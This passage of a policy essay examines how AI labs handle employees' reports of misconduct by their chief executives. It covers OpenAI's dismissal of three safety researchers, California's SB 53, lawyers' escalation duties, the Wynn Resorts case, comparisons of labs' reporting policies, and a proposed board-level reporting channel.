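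Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave them in person. Korbak said it was how he had communicated with METR, and that he was told this only verbally. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang said it was her access to an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

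OpenAI denies that it punished them for their views. On October 9 it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also said it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust".

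This account is quite plausible. A lab has secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and it can't let each researcher decide what to share. The former employees themselves say that one of them opened an executive's sensitive email and the other two were in extensive contact with outsiders. If OpenAI found something worse, it might have ordinary legal reasons for not publishing it. But it has not said publicly which rules the three broke, or how, so nobody outside the company can check its version against theirs. It would help to see the policies in force at the time, and to know whether other staff did the same things without losing their jobs.

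Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. The accusation holds only if contact with evaluators was the reason for the firings, which Korbak's and Balesni's recollections support but OpenAI's statements do not.

SB 53 would probably not have helped them much, even though safety researchers are the people most likely to count as covered employees. The law does not protect disclosures to METR or rival labs. It arguably protects disclosures to directors, as people with authority over the employee, but Balesni's work with them, as the letter describes it, was a policy project rather than a report of a danger or violation. Even if one of the three had made a protected report, OpenAI would presumably argue that it acted for a legitimate and independent reason, the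 breach of its information rules.

The engineer would face the same difficulty. To report the chief executive's order, she would have to open an internal record, perhaps copy it, and describe an unreleased model to people who may not normally see such details. A company with broad rules on sensitive information could decide that one of these steps broke them. She would be safest if she copied as little as possible and sent it only through the official channel.

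Former colleagues may become more cautious whichever account is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." They have an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it.

### Stock and silence

Frontier labs pay staff much of their compensation in shares, which gives employees two financial reasons to keep quiet. An employee usually earns the shares over several years and loses the unearned part if the company dismisses her. The shares she already owns may also fall in value if her accusation becomes a scandal. Anonymity helps protect her from dismissal for as long as nobody identifies her, but it doesn't protect the value of her shares. Owning shares could also encourage her to report misconduct, since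 an owner has a reason to want it stopped while it is still small, but that motive seems weak for someone who owns a tiny fraction of the company.

The best-known case at a lab involves a departure rather than a report. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a signatory of the 2024 letter, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He said this meant giving up money worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. His case shows how large the sums can be for an ordinary employee. It is poor evidence of how many people stay silent for such sums, because he turned the money down, and those who accept it are much harder to count.

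SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it still lets labs pay staff in shares that they forfeit when they leave. An engineer with two years of unvested stock could therefore have a clear legal right to report the chief executive and still lose shares worth more than her house if the company narrowed three suspects down to her and she had to leave.

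## Compliance and legal staff who open the report

Suppose the engineer takes the risk and reports the chief executive's private copy of the model through the hotline's web form. The vendor forwards her message, and a member of the compliance team opens it the next morning. That person now largely determines whether any director reads it.

The compliance officer has to decide what kind of report this is. An unexplained copy of a model could count as theft of company property, a breach of security rules, a safety concern or a misunderstanding, and each is handled through a different process. Somebody then has to choose an investigator. The security team is the obvious choice because it can read the server logs, but its head may answer to the chief executive and its staff may have helped make the copy. Somebody also has to judge whether the matter is serious enough for the board. Any of these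 decisions can stop a report without anyone hiding it. For example, the engineer's finding could defensibly be summarized as "Irregular access request, research servers, low severity", and few directors who read that would ask to see the file.

Even an honest compliance officer will probably want more evidence before forwarding an accusation against the chief executive than the same one against a junior manager, because a mistake would have much worse consequences. The officer's boss is often the general counsel, who depends on the chief executive, and the officer may hold unvested shares, as the engineer does. Asking for more evidence also feels like diligence, so the officer may not notice that they are applying a higher standard.

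### What the company's lawyers owe, and to whom

Most compliance officers would take a report like this to a company lawyer, who has professional duties that the compliance officer may not have. Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some version, makes the organisation itself the client. A lawyer who knows that an officer is violating a legal obligation to the company, or breaking the law in a way that others could attribute to the company, must act in the company's best interest if substantial injury to the company is likely. Normally that means taking the matter to a higher authority inside the company and, if the circumstances warrant it, to the highest one, usually the board. A lawyer who is fired for doing so must try to make sure that the board learns of the firing.

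This rule is sensible for accusations against a chief executive, since only the board ranks higher. But it applies only when the lawyer knows of the wrongdoing, and an anonymous message rarely establishes that. A lawyer can't ignore the obvious, but could properly conclude that one unverified report proves nothing yet. The conduct must also break a legal duty. Taking an AI model for personal use might break the chief executive's duty of loyalty to the company, but releasing a model before the safety tests had finished might not break any. If the directors hear of the problem and do nothing, the model rule authorises the lawyer to tell outsiders in limited circumstances, but California's version does not, so a lawyer there has few options left.

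Some lawyers for listed companies have a stricter duty under Part 205 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, which followed the Enron scandal. Credible evidence of a material violation triggers the duty, even if the lawyer isn't sure, and the violation can be a serious breach of an executive's duty to the company. The lawyer first takes the evidence to the chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. The chief legal officer must look into it. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that the first step would be futile may go straight to the directors. This exception suits accusations against chief executives, but it is optional, and a cautious lawyer will still take the first step.

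Part 205 covers only lawyers who do securities work for the company. At Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, it applies to the lawyers who prepare public filings, but perhaps not to the employment lawyer who reads hotline reports. It probably applies to nobody at OpenAI while the company's listing papers are still a confidential draft. Neither rule covers compliance officers who are not acting as lawyers.

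Neither rule guarantees the reporter anything. She isn't the client, and a lawyer who talks to her is gathering facts for the company, which may later use them against her. The company also controls the attorney-client privilege, the right to keep confidential legal advice out of court. If she sued for retaliation, it could try to withhold its lawyers' emails about her report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch helps to lead, raises this problem in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It repeats the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower", and the center's advice to avoid internal channels in general, particularly those run by a legal department.

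The figures behind that advice support it less than they seem to. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most insiders report internally first, including 75 percent of those with successful SEC cases in 2021, and a company can't punish someone for a report to a regulator that it never hears about. Internal reporters would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if most of them came to no harm. AIWI's recommendation to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything high-stakes doesn't depend on the statistic.

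### When an officer must pass a warning up

Delaware law puts a separate duty on a company's senior executives, whether or not they are lawyers. Stockholders of McDonald's sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, who had lost his job within days of the chief executive's dismissal in 2019. They alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed women himself. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed and ruled that officers, like directors, owe the company a duty of oversight. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the area they run, and must report red flags upward. Their duty is usually limited to that area, although Laster thought they might also have to report an especially egregious red flag elsewhere.

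This ruling seems to apply squarely to a general counsel or chief compliance officer who suppresses a credible accusation against the chief executive. Handling reports is that officer's responsibility, and when the chief executive is the one accused, reporting "upward" can only sensibly mean reporting to the board. Before 2023 a lawyer could have argued for the same duty, but no Delaware court had stated it so clearly for officers.

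Few people will fear the ruling, though. Stockholders must show that the officer acted in bad faith by consciously ignoring the warning. An officer who classified a report carelessly, or who sincerely thought it was nonsense, has not breached the duty. The compliance employee who opens the message is usually too junior to count as an officer. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. The court later dismissed the case against Fairhurst because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unfit to make that decision. A reporter whose message was never acted on can't sue under the ruling, and a stockholder would struggle to discover the message without access to company records.

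### Wynn Resorts

The clearest documented case of senior staff keeping accusations about a chief executive to themselves occurred at the casino company Wynn Resorts. Its founder, Steve Wynn, was chairman and chief executive until February 2018, when he resigned less than two weeks after The Wall Street Journal reported allegations that he had sexually harassed or coerced employees over many years. He has denied all of the allegations. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission, which had licensed the company to build a casino near Boston, then investigated what people inside the company had known.

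In 2005 a manicurist at the company's Las Vegas casino accused Wynn of raping her. He paid $7.5 million to settle, through a separate legal entity that kept the settlement hidden. Senior executives learned of the accusation at the time, but nobody opened the investigation that the company's harassment policy required. The commission's investigators concluded that a group of executives, some of them in the legal department, had known of allegations against Wynn over the years, and that some had helped conceal them with the assistance of outside lawyers.

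In April 2019 the commission fined the company $35 million. It also fined Matthew Maddox, Wynn's successor as chief executive, $500,000, partly because he had failed to require an investigation of a complaint he knew about. It let the company keep its licence but required an independent monitor.

Wynn Resorts was a listed company throughout, with an audit committee and a written policy on harassment. Under Rule 1.13, its lawyers' client was the company, and Part 205 had been in force since 2003. The staff who received the accusations had these rules, but they worked for a founder who controlled their careers, and they treated complaints about him differently from complaints about anyone else. Sexual misconduct is also an easier case for a gatekeeper than the engineer's, because everybody understands the allegation and the policy is clear. A compliance officer who wanted a reason not to forward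 a technical report about model weights would find one much more quickly.

The Massachusetts investigators started only after a newspaper published the story, and they could compel the company's cooperation because it needed a casino licence. AI labs need no such licence, so a similar silence at a lab could last longer.

### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI has published more about how its staff handle reports than any other lab. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, is 13 pages long and covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides reports into "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns", and a report's treatment depends heavily on its category.

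Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. An employee can report it to a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department, the security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line. The company then proceeds as follows:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report, typically to compliance, employee relations or security staff. It may drop a report that is too vague to investigate.
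3. The investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as human resources, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any discipline.
5. The company normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days of the report, and reports the outcome as openly as privacy and the law allow.
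6. For some kinds of report, including retaliation and harassment, staff may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

This process is reasonable for accusations against most people, but the fourth step fails when the accused is the chief executive, who has no manager except the board. The policy does not provide for that case. It also does not specify who could pass the conflict check when every investigator ultimately works for the accused. At the second step, the company "may" notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The staff who assign the case also make that judgment.

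An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers that staff raise such concerns in ordinary meetings, but they can also take them to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line. Compliance staff then work with subject experts to check whether "the right decision makers" made, or are making, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the concern is a business or policy matter in which the appropriate people took part, or they may escalate it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and the policy does not provide for interviews or a finding about who did what.

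Such a review may be right for an ordinary dispute about a launch. Two capable researchers can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate without either having done anything wrong, and an investigation would damage their discussion. But the review's test hardly works against a chief executive. At most companies the chief executive is the right decision maker and probably had as much information as anyone, so one who knowingly released a dangerous model could pass.

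If the engineer worked at OpenAI, she would therefore want her report on the misconduct route, and she would have good arguments for it under the policy. Its examples of misconduct include bypassing access controls and using company resources or property "for personal purposes". Intentional violations of AI safety policies also count, but the policy lists breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework, as AI safety concerns. Her legal footing under SB 53 is strongest if she presents the order as a breach of the published framework, yet under OpenAI's policy that wording could send her report to the weaker process. She should state both grounds and put the private use of company property first, though the compliance team will still choose the route.

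The 2026 policy is weaker than its predecessor in some respects. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the company had a process for escalating certain categories of misconduct "directly to the Audit Committee". The 2024 text didn't name the categories, but a set process leaves staff less discretion than the new policy's "may", which OpenAI (2026) repeated in an accompanying note saying that certain issues "may also be shared" with the committee. The older policy also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The new one says that the company will respect requests for anonymity and cannot access the data that would identify employees, but it no longer contains the ban. Protecting that data doesn't prevent every search, since Barclays' chief executive could look for a letter's author without any hotline data.

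### AIWI's assessment

AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy with a group of scholars and whistleblower lawyers and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In its preliminary review of the 2026 text, the group found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five the group considered critical. OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before receiving the feedback, so the recommendations may not account for all of the changes.

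The group welcomed the new deadlines, the separate category for safety concerns and the compliance team's larger role. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a Transformer article published before the revision, had complained that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against anyone who used them. Compliance staff now coordinate the process, which partly answers that complaint, but AIWI notes that OpenAI has not explained how independent they are of the legal department, human resources or the executives. If the head of compliance still answers to the general counsel, reports will still end up with the general counsel.

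Several gaps that AIWI found matter a good deal to a reporter who accuses the chief executive. The policy has no separate path for reports of misconduct by senior leaders. It gives the reporter no appeal, for instance to the Safety and Security Committee, if she disagrees with the outcome. It does not commit the company to telling the board regularly about reports, although SB 53 requires large frontier developers to do so every quarter. Outside the European Union, it doesn't require staff to get the reporter's consent before sharing details that could identify her.

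AIWI treats a separate process for reports about senior leaders as an SB 53 requirement that OpenAI's policy omits. That seems slightly too strong. The statute requires the company to exclude accused officers and directors from the quarterly sharing, but not to handle the case separately in the meantime. AIWI concedes that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down. That is quite possible, but an engineer deciding whether to send a report can only read the written policy.

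The policy may open the anonymous channel to more people than the law requires. It doesn't limit the channel to "covered employees", which AIWI takes to mean that OpenAI lets everyone use it for concerns under SB 53. If so, an assistant or a finance manager who saw the chief executive misuse a model could at least get a report to the compliance team.

### The other labs

In December 2025, Anthropic published a reporting policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under an internal policy that it has not released. According to AIWI's account of the December version, anonymous reports go through an outside vendor to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. AIWI did not describe any special provision for reports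 about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so by default they would go to Kaplan, his co-founder. The president, who is the alternative recipient, is Amodei's sister. She also sits on the board, so a report sent to her would reach a director, but few employees would consider her neutral about an accusation against her brother.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the revision had added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, nonetheless gave Anthropic zero out of ten for a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors. The index relies on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. For labs that have published little, readers also need the previous year's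 answers, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| Company | Published policy | Main recipients | Directors as recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance team, for safety concerns and the hotline | Not named in the policy; named in its survey answer |
| Anthropic | Breaches of the safety framework only | Responsible Scaling Officer; the president if that officer is accused (December 2025) | Only through the president, who is a director |
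| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Several, including compliance and legal staff | Named in its 2025 survey answer |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned for AI risks: a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not named in the plan |
| xAI | None | Manager, legal department or human resources (2025 survey answer) | Not named in its survey answer |

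Meta's plan would send every report about AI risk to the Chief AI Officer, among others, presumably even a report that accuses that officer. A report about the chief executive would go to people who work under him. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing the protocol, so it may still add an exception for such reports. xAI's answers date from before its merger with SpaceX, whose audit committee may now provide a route that xAI lacked.

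The index does not grade Microsoft, but the Future of Life Institute mentions it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its reporting system and publishes annual statistics on it. None of the five labs in the table does as much, although Microsoft has so many businesses that company-wide statistics would reveal little about its AI staff.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored ten out of ten for having a separate channel for reports about executives. OpenAI's score may be based on its survey response, which said that employees can report to a board member or board committee, but the policy's list of people to approach does not include a director or explain how to contact one. The list only gives examples, so an employee could write to a director without breaking the policy, though she would have to find the address herself. The same scoring table gives OpenAI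 zero for two-way anonymous communication, which its policy clearly offers, so no individual score is strong evidence.

The survey's question about independence is even less informative, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all chose the strongest available answer, that their staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Yet these companies have very different policies, and one has published none. A compliance team may well have the authority on paper to investigate the chief executive, but it is harder to know whether its members would use it, and whether they would have to tell a director that they had begun. The index's score for having an impartial recipient, ideally attached to the board, distinguishes the companies better. Google DeepMind received eight out of ten, Anthropic five, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI three each.

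Policies also help only the people who know about them. AIWI interviewed current and former lab insiders for *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges labs to publish their policies, and found that many did not know of or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey was uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said the company automatically told managers when somebody attended training on the reporting process. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually distrustful. But a company that told managers who attended the training would alert them to potential reporters before anyone had reported anything.

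### The case for handling reports in-house

OpenAI defends its approach to safety concerns by pointing out that resolving them can be "a high context endeavor", and this is a good argument. A compliance officer with good access to the lab's researchers could find out in an afternoon whether unguarded copies of models are routine, which form people use to request one, and whether the chief executive's order looked normal. An audit committee chair who used to run a bank would have to hire somebody and wait weeks for the same answers, a delay that matters if the copy is dangerous.

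In-house staff can also sort a large number of reports. Directors who received every complaint about a manager's temper or an expense claim would soon stop reading them. Some reports about chief executives are trivial too, and a board that investigated each one would badly disrupt the company and give anyone with a grudge an easy way to harm the chief executive. A good compliance team keeps trivial reports from taking up directors' time and protects people who are falsely accused.

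Investigators' access to technical knowledge varies between labs. OpenAI's investigators can consult the company's AI experts while shielding the details of a case. Google DeepMind said in the 2025 survey that its reporting team includes AI experts and can pay for outside ones without management's approval. Google DeepMind's arrangement looks better for accusations against the chief executive, because OpenAI's requires the investigator to consult someone who works for the accused. In the engineer's case, the people with the most context are the two colleagues who removed the safeguards.

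The speed and context that in-house staff bring are good reasons to have them examine a report, but much weaker reasons to let them decide whether the board sees it. On the day an accusation against the chief executive arrives, a compliance officer could send the original text to an independent director and start checking the logs. The director could then pursue the accusation even if the officer wrongly dismissed it. Some of the reports would be foolish, but accusations against one person should be few enough for the director to read.

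### Does reporting to the board help?

Under the US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, a company convicted of a crime can get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme. It normally loses this credit if senior executives took part in the crime, but it can keep the credit if, among other conditions, the person who runs the programme has direct reporting obligations to the board or a board committee. This means the person has express authority to communicate personally and promptly with directors about any suspected crime, and to report to them on the programme at least once a year. Many companies have changed their reporting lines to meet this condition. The chance of a lower fine gives lawyers a reason to recommend direct reporting, but it is not evidence that direct reporting uncovers more misconduct.

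Direct evidence is scarce. The ideal study would compare what happened to accusations against chief executives at companies where compliance answers to the board and at otherwise similar companies where it answers to the general counsel. Such accusations are rare and companies hide them, so nobody is likely to have the data.

Research on a narrower task is mildly encouraging. Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor found in 2011 that executives made smaller profits from trading their own company's shares where the general counsel had to approve each trade, though those companies may also have been more careful in other ways. The finding suggests that in-house lawyers can restrain powerful colleagues to some extent, at least when a rule forces the colleague to ask first. A chief executive who orders a private copy of a model doesn't ask for approval, so the lawyer has to raise the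 matter unprompted.

AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This suggests that a busy reporting system is a good sign, perhaps because staff trust it, or because well-run companies both receive more reports and stay out of trouble. But the result concerns the volume of reports, and a company with a busy hotline could still keep every report about the chief executive from its directors.

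A lab could settle part of the question about itself by publishing how many reports its channel receives and how many of them staff escalate to the board. Senator Warren's office (2024) released an August 2024 letter asking Sam Altman for both numbers for the Integrity Line. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its channel and has committed to monitoring how well it follows its reporting policy. But none of the labs regularly publishes how many reports its directors see.

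## Keeping a report from the person it accuses

A compliance team that tells the directors about the engineer's report must also decide whether to tell the chief executive. SB 53's duty to share reports with officers and directors every quarter, in section 1107.1(e)(2)(A), has an exception in subparagraph (B). If a covered employee has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director, "subparagraph (A) shall not apply with respect to that officer or director" (text from Counsel Stack).

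### What the exception does

The exception allows the company to withhold an accusation from the chief executive it names, but doesn't require it to. Without the exception, the company would have to pass the accusation on within about three months. A compliance officer who forwards the engineer's report to the chief executive the next morning has not broken subparagraph (B). Legislators wrote outright bans elsewhere in the same section, such as the one on retaliation, so a court might hesitate to read another into this sentence. The engineer's lawyer could argue that the clause requires a "reasonable" process, and that a process that shows accusations to the accused is not reasonable. That is a good argument, since the exception has no obvious purpose other than keeping accusations from the accused, but it is untested.

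Lawyers' summaries can make the rule sound stronger than it is. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note for employers, says companies must share "summaries" every quarter except with people "implicated in the alleged wrongdoing". The statute requires companies to share the disclosures themselves, and it excludes only the people a report accuses. Suppose the engineer reports the chief executive for ordering a private copy of the model, without knowing that the general counsel approved the order. The general counsel is implicated but not accused, so the company must still share the report with the general counsel.

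The rest of the wording matters too:

- "A covered employee": the exception depends on the job of whoever wrote the report, which the company can't check if the report is anonymous. A sensible company would presume that every anonymous reporter is covered.
- "Has alleged": an accusation is enough, without proof, but there has to be one. If the engineer protects herself by asking only for an inventory of model copies, she has accused nobody, and the company must share her request with the chief executive. She would do better to name the chief executive and leave out how she knows.
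- "Wrongdoing": the section doesn't define it. A compliance officer who files her report as a question about access rights might conclude that she has alleged none.
- "In a disclosure or response": she can apparently trigger the exception later, by naming the chief executive in a follow-up message. By then the company may have circulated her first one.
- "That officer or director": everyone else is still due the report, including officers whose pay and careers depend on the accused.

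At Anthropic, for example, a report that accused only Dario Amodei would still have to go to his sister, who is both an officer and a director. The statute refers to "officers and directors" without "all", so a company could perhaps comply by telling only some of each. A cautious company lawyer would probably send the report to everyone it doesn't accuse.

The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a report contains an accusation, or who should receive the report instead of the accused. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's critique of an early draft, objected that the bill set no minimum standards for handling or investigating reports. The final law doesn't set any either.

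### Three hard cases

If the accused chief executive is also a director, the exception applies to the person in both roles. But a Delaware director is normally entitled to see the company's records and its legal advice, so the chief executive could ask for the report as a director. Delaware's Court of Chancery has accepted that a board can withhold legal advice from a director by openly forming a committee without that director, or once the director's interests clearly conflict with the company's. Forming such a committee after the engineer's report arrives would normally take a board vote, and the chief executive would be entitled to notice of the meeting. The board therefore has to form the committee, and give it authority over this kind of report, before anybody files one.

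A report might instead accuse the chief executive and the general counsel together. Both drop off the list of people the company must tell, but the lawyers and compliance officers who prepare the quarterly material may work for the general counsel. The exception doesn't affect them, because they aren't accused and some are too junior to be officers, so they can read the report and must decide how to describe their own boss's conduct to the directors. The company needs somebody outside that chain to take over, such as a law firm the audit committee has already hired. Otherwise the most serious accusations, in which the general counsel helps the chief executive, go to the staff least able to handle them.

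In the third case, the company follows the law carefully, but the chief executive still learns of the accusation. Suppose each officer receives a quarterly file of numbered reports, and the chief executive's copy covers cases 41 to 47 but omits case 44. Renumbering the cases would hide the gap only until the chief executive compared files with the finance chief, whose copy has one more report. Withholding the whole file would be an even clearer sign, because the company has to send it in any quarter when nobody has accused the chief executive.

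A company can make such gaps less informative. It can give cases random numbers, print on every file that it may be incomplete, and routinely send each officer a slightly different selection, as far as the duty to share allows. The independent directors can meet without executives at every board meeting, so that a private session doesn't signal trouble. These measures will probably fail if the other officers talk. It is safer to assume that the chief executive will learn of the accusation around the time the quarterly file goes out, so the directors must have copied the server records by then.

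### Rules that bypass management

Federal law, by contrast, makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for the procedure for complaints about accounts. This requirement comes from Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Rule 10A-3, the audit-committee rule described earlier, puts it into effect. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) justifies the requirement on the grounds that managers may not report their own questionable practices and that employees may fear reprisals. It also says the committee needs its own money because, if management could refuse to pay the committee's advisers, both the committee and the advisers might be less willing to challenge management.

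All of this applies equally to a chief executive's use of an AI model, but the rule covers only accounting and auditing matters. The engineer could try to fit her report under it. A listed company has to tell investors about executives' personal benefits above a fairly low value, and a private copy of the model, with free computing power to run it, may be one. If the company hasn't recorded the benefit, she has at least a plausible concern about its books. That would be a strange way to describe the problem, though, and the committee might settle the matter by correcting the pay disclosure.

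Even for accounting complaints, the rule doesn't guarantee that a report reaches the audit committee unfiltered. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the committee must establish procedures for complaints "received by the listed issuer", meaning the company, so it can approve a procedure in which the compliance team opens everything and forwards only what it considers serious. The SEC left the details to each committee, reasoning that a small company and a multinational need different systems. Some investors, along with consultants and vendors who sell such systems, had wanted the SEC to prescribe the details. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the act nor the rules specified what a committee must do with a complaint after receiving it.

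The hotlines seem to have produced poor results in the first decade. Lipman's *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* concluded that they had mostly failed to get managers to go over the heads of the chief executive or finance chief. The paper draws on a 2011 survey, and practice may have improved since. But its findings suggest that employees won't necessarily use a channel just because the audit committee formally owns it.

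Rule 10A-3 now applies to Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. A listed company can't avoid it by having no audit committee, because the whole board then counts as the committee and every director must be independent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI has put off its expected listing, so the rule won't apply to it for some months.

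The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more subjects. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and designate an "impartial" person or department to follow up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months after that. The engineer could argue much more easily that the chief executive's subordinate isn't impartial than that a process run by that subordinate isn't "reasonable". She could also go straight to a public authority.

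The EU Whistleblower Directive lets the company choose the impartial person who follows up on reports, and its preamble suggests that smaller companies might pick an officer well placed to report directly to the head of the organisation. That works for most accusations but badly when the head is the person accused. The directive would also be little help to an engineer employed in San Francisco, although a lab with European offices could apply the same standard everywhere.

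ISO 37002, a guideline the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021, could help such a lab write its procedure. Its principles are trust, impartiality and protection, and it covers how to receive, assess and address a report and then conclude the case. It recommends that the people who run the system have direct access to the board. The guideline is voluntary, and a company can adopt it and still let the chief executive's own staff decide what to send to the board.

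Since March 2016, British financial regulators have required larger banks and insurers to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director, who is personally responsible for overseeing the independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing system. The champion doesn't have to handle individual cases. An employee at least knows the name of a director who doesn't work for the chief executive, and the regulator knows whom to question if the system fails. Barclays' chief executive began looking for the author of an anonymous letter three months after the rule took effect, so a champion clearly can't prevent every abuse. Still, this is the easiest of these ideas for an AI lab to copy, since it requires only a board resolution and a willing director.

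### A design for a lab

A lab could combine these rules into a channel that sends accusations against senior people past the staff who depend on them. For the engineer, it might work like this:

1. She opens a web form run by an outside vendor, which works under a contract with the audit committee. The form asks whom the report is about and who else should not see it.
2. The vendor's software checks those names against a list that the committee has approved. If she names the chief executive, the general counsel, the head of compliance or any director, the report goes straight to a designated independent director. If she has accused that director, it goes to another one.
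3. The director reads the original text through an account that the company's IT staff can't open. No employee receives a copy or an alert.
4. A law firm and a technical expert, both hired by the committee in advance, secure the relevant records. The director then decides which employees can safely help and when to tell the chief executive.
5. The vendor records each step, including who opened the report, in a log that management can neither edit nor delete.

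Checking the names on the form will miss some reports. Somebody might write "the person who signed off on this" without naming anyone, so the vendor should also have a trained reader check the text and send doubtful cases to the director. The director will occasionally receive a minor complaint that mentions the chief executive, such as one about parking, but that seems a small drawback. Only the committee should be able to change the list of names, and the software should require two directors to approve any change. Otherwise, a chief executive who expected to be reported could have somebody change the list first.

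Directors should be able to check that nobody has altered the log, rather than rely on the vendor's promise. A standard method is to compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing even one character of an entry then changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. A director who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change, even if the vendor helped make it. The method can't show that the entries are true, or reveal a report that the vendor never entered. To let the engineer check that her report was entered, the vendor could give her its fingerprint as a receipt and show all staff the full list of fingerprints every quarter. The chief executive could work out the number of reports from the length of the list, so the vendor should add a varying number of dummy entries.

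Under SB 53, once a quarter has passed, the company must share the engineer's report with officers who aren't accused in it, and they may tell the chief executive. The committee can use the time before then to secure evidence, but it can't safely wait until its investigation ends to share the report. Legislators could fix this by letting a company send accusations against senior executives to a committee of independent directors instead of the usual officers and directors. They could also turn the exception for the accused into a ban on showing them the report until the committee agrees.

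### Objections

Under this design, a loyal and honest chief executive might spend weeks under a secret inquiry over something they could perhaps have explained in five minutes if asked. That is a real drawback, but the secrecy only has to last until the directors have secured the evidence, which might take two days in the engineer's case. The chief executive should then learn the substance of the accusation and have a proper chance to answer it before the directors reach any finding. The EU directive similarly preserves the accused's presumption of innocence and right to be heard.

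Secrecy is harder to defend when the report also reveals a present danger. If the engineer had found that the unguarded copy was open to the internet, somebody would have to disconnect it immediately, and the chief executive might be best able to order this. The director could tell the security team about the technical problem without mentioning the accusation. This would probably alert the chief executive and might identify the engineer, but leaving a dangerous model exposed to protect an investigation would be the wrong choice.

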